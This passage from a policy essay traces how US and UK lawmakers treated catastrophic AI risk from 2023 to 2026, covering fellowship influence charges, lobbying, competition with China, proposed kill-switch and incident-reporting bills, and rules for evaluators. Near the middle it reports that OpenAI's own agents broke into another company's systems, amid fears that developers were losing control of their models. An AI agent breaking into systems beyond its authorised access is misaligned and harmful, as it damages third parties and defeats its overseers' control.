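Other legislators believed the warnings because of who gave them. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said anyone who told the president the risk was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Dozens of members called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's resignation (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon had given up shares to speak, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Members had heard similar arguments from nonprofits for years, so the speaker's identity probably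 explains much of the stronger response. They were right to give extra weight to warnings from people who sacrificed something to speak.

Objections to the evidence differ from the charges of influence, which discount a claim because of who makes it. The House Science Committee's letter of December 2023 criticised research methods, and the Lords committee judged that an existential catastrophe within ten years was highly unlikely. A senior House Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who made "extreme predictions" usually damaged their own credibility. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, wanted Congress to hold off because the subject was too complex, but he did not think the danger was a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to questioning motives when he said that a catastrophe always appears shortly before an election.

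In 2024 and 2025, policymakers were more accepting of concerns about catastrophic risk than one might expect if the charges had worked. In April 2024, six months after the report on the fellows, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Richard Blumenthal, who had more reason than most to be embarrassed because his fellow had come from OpenAI, later introduced a bill with the Republican Josh Hawley for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. In September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

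Two amateur surveys cover the whole of Congress. *What Washington says about AGI*, by Zephaniah Roe (January 2026), found that few members had taken the prospect of human-level AI seriously in public, and that ideology did not distinguish them from other members. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (November 2026), Amram counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Both surveys used AI models to find and grade the statements. Amram checked nearly every senator's grade but could not check the House as thoroughly. The surveys also used different scales, so comparing them does not measure growth in concern. A researcher could get much closer to an answer by grouping the same statements by the reason each member gave, then comparing those from before October 2023 with those from after.

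### Other causes of the cooler policy of 2024 and 2025

Governments became less interested in catastrophic risk for a time. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute the next month. Elections, competition with China and lobbying could each explain part of this.

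#### Changes of government

In the United States, federal policy changed the day the new president took office. Attitudes in Congress had also become more divided by party. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that Democrats mostly wanted more guardrails and Republicans mostly favoured a hands-off approach. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that in three years much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt". This split does not contradict Roe's finding, because a member can take powerful AI seriously and still oppose regulation. But it fits badly with the idea that the charges drove the change, because Politico's report had involved the offices of both parties, and a scandal about fellows should have made Democrats more wary too.

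Labour won the July 2024 election in Britain on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By February 2025 ministers had put the bill off, and the Guardian reported that they wanted to align themselves with Trump's administration. This was about three months after Trump's election but sixteen months after The Citizens published its investigation.

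#### Competition with China

Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China, when neither the administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI much. A congressional advisory commission on China had recommended a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in every area. In its July 2025 action plan, the White House called AI a race whose winner would "set global AI standards", according to WCBM's *At Townhall Live, Lawmakers Say Trump’s Federal AI Framework Is Critical*.

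Politicians can fear China and still think AI is dangerous. At a hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* of the last humans fighting a rogue AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). He called the scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" and warned in the same speech that China was trying to dominate AGI. The action plan also told officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to tighten the screening of synthetic genes. Competition with China therefore mainly changed what politicians thought they could do about the danger without falling behind. Competition was still a strong argument in September 2026, when Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over whether to slow down.

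#### Lobbying and political money

The industry's lobbying grew quickly during the same period. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 648 companies lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023, TechCrunch reported in January 2025. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over that time, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

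Six large technology companies already had one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Moran, or more than 350 in total. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices over three years. The lobbyists work on taxes and trade as well as AI, and a fellow inside an office can do more than a lobbyist outside it, but the difference in scale is very large.

The industry-linked donations of over $180 million were for the 2026 midterms, so they cannot have caused decisions in 2024. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political committee, started only in August 2025, although legislators may have worried about such spending before any of it reached a race. Despite their spending, companies also failed to get what much of the industry wanted most, a ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove one from a budget bill, and a second attempt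 to pass one failed that December. Stopping new federal rules was easier for companies, because Congress passes few laws on any subject and lobbying against new legislation usually succeeds.

The change of president best explains the timing of the American turn, and China and lobbying help explain why Congress did not replace what Trump had revoked. The charges may have supplied some of its language. Forlini reads the later attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it "hardens into legislation". That describes what officials hoped to do, but by autumn 2026 it was not clear that they were succeeding.

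### The return of the subject in 2026

The Trump administration, the most hostile that effective altruism had faced, began to treat frontier models as dangerous. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive. David Sacks had left his job as an adviser earlier in the year, though a member of the National Economic Council continued to argue for his views.

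In June Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But within weeks the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system. Whether or not it is one, it went further than Biden's reporting rules.

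Members of Congress proposed a range of laws:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced at the end of June, would make frontier companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would make leading companies keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models.
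- Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, want the standards agency NIST to write standards that would let an organisation identify every AI agent on its network, monitor it and cut it off.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

None of the bills had become law by mid-November. When the September alarm began, the House had only a few working days left before the election, and Speaker Johnson used them for a bill on data centres and electricity. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu had complained that he could not name one law from the House leadership that term with any guardrails on AI, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*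 (2026).

Trump's statements changed several times. In mid-September he called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Early in November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". By then, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. One of them, Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

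Incidents explain much of the revival. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) connects the new proposals to fears, after a series of cyberattacks, that developers were losing control of their models. OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into another company's systems, so senators did not have to trust a fellow or a think tank to know that something had gone wrong. Incidents do not explain all of the revival, since Moran introduced the reporting bill about a month before OpenAI's disclosure.

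The government's renewed interest in catastrophic risk weakens the ideology charge in particular, because this government openly despised the movement whose beliefs were supposed to be the only reason for that interest. It arranged early access to new models in the same year that its officials attacked effective altruists by name. Officials worried mostly about cyberattacks and Chinese access rather than extinction, so they had not adopted the movement's whole view. But they had come to want one of the measures that people funded by Open Philanthropy had long recommended.

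The network may still have influenced what politicians proposed. Its grantees had spent years working on pre-release testing and chip controls, so these ideas were ready when politicians wanted to act. People from the network also remained welcome as experts. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra to a private bipartisan briefing on 16 September. Cotra had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy for years. That job did not disqualify her from advising senators, even after three years of charges against the funder.

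### Staff, disclosure and the rules for evaluators

At least one member of Congress is trying to address the shortage of technical staff that made outside fellows attractive. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Moran plans to add a fellow who would work only on AI to his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Most of Congress's technical experts work for committees, and Moran does not sit on the ones that handle the main AI bills. He sits on the Ethics Committee, which interprets the House's rules on privately paid fellows.

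Moran cited the need for expertise and did not mention outside influence. Direct hiring would still answer part of the conflict-of-interest charge, because the fellow would owe the job to the member. If the office also paid the salary, no donor would be involved. The ideology charge would remain, because the people with the right experience come from the same small field whoever pays them.

Others want Congress to revive its former research body, the Office of Technology Assessment. Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project argues for this, and so did a 2018 paper from the free-market R Street Institute that Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* cites. The old office sent full reports to the committees that had requested them and summaries to every member. Expanding the Government Accountability Office's technology work would be cheaper. Either option would let a senator check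 a fellow's advice with someone who did not depend on the same funder. Senator Ruben Gallego has instead proposed a select committee on AI. The anonymous Democrat who doubted Coxon liked that idea because the committee's staff could learn the subject so that other offices would not have to.

Disclosure has changed less. Neither chamber is known to have tightened its rules on outside-paid fellows because of the dispute, and outside programmes continue. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* introduced a new group working on AI safety. Eric Schmidt's money had earlier reached White House staff through the federation, a nonprofit. The Trump administration has been no more open than its predecessor. In early November it was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information.

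One proposal, if it exists in the form described, would turn the conflict-of-interest charge into law. Some bills would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to evaluate AI models. In November 2026 ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, described conditions that people involved in writing such a bill had mentioned at a Washington event:

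- An evaluator would have to be a for-profit company.
- It could not hire anyone from a frontier laboratory until some time after that person had resigned, even if the person owned no shares.
- It could not take money from funders affiliated with a laboratory. This might exclude every organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

This is one participant's account of private conversations, and the writer could not share a draft or name the speakers. The writer works in AI safety and strongly opposes the conditions, which might shut out evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. No published bill is known to contain the conditions.

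The conditions would also fit the problem badly. The companies a for-profit evaluator examines usually pay its fees, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a grant from a foundation whose donor once owned shares. Credit-rating agencies were paid this way before 2008, and gave their highest grades to mortgage securities whose sellers paid them. A waiting period makes more sense, but it would keep out many people who know how the models work, including any who left a laboratory in protest. Congress would also have to define "affiliated". A badly worded bill could bar grants from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who no longer own Anthropic shares, while allowing money from a venture capital firm with shares in several AI companies.
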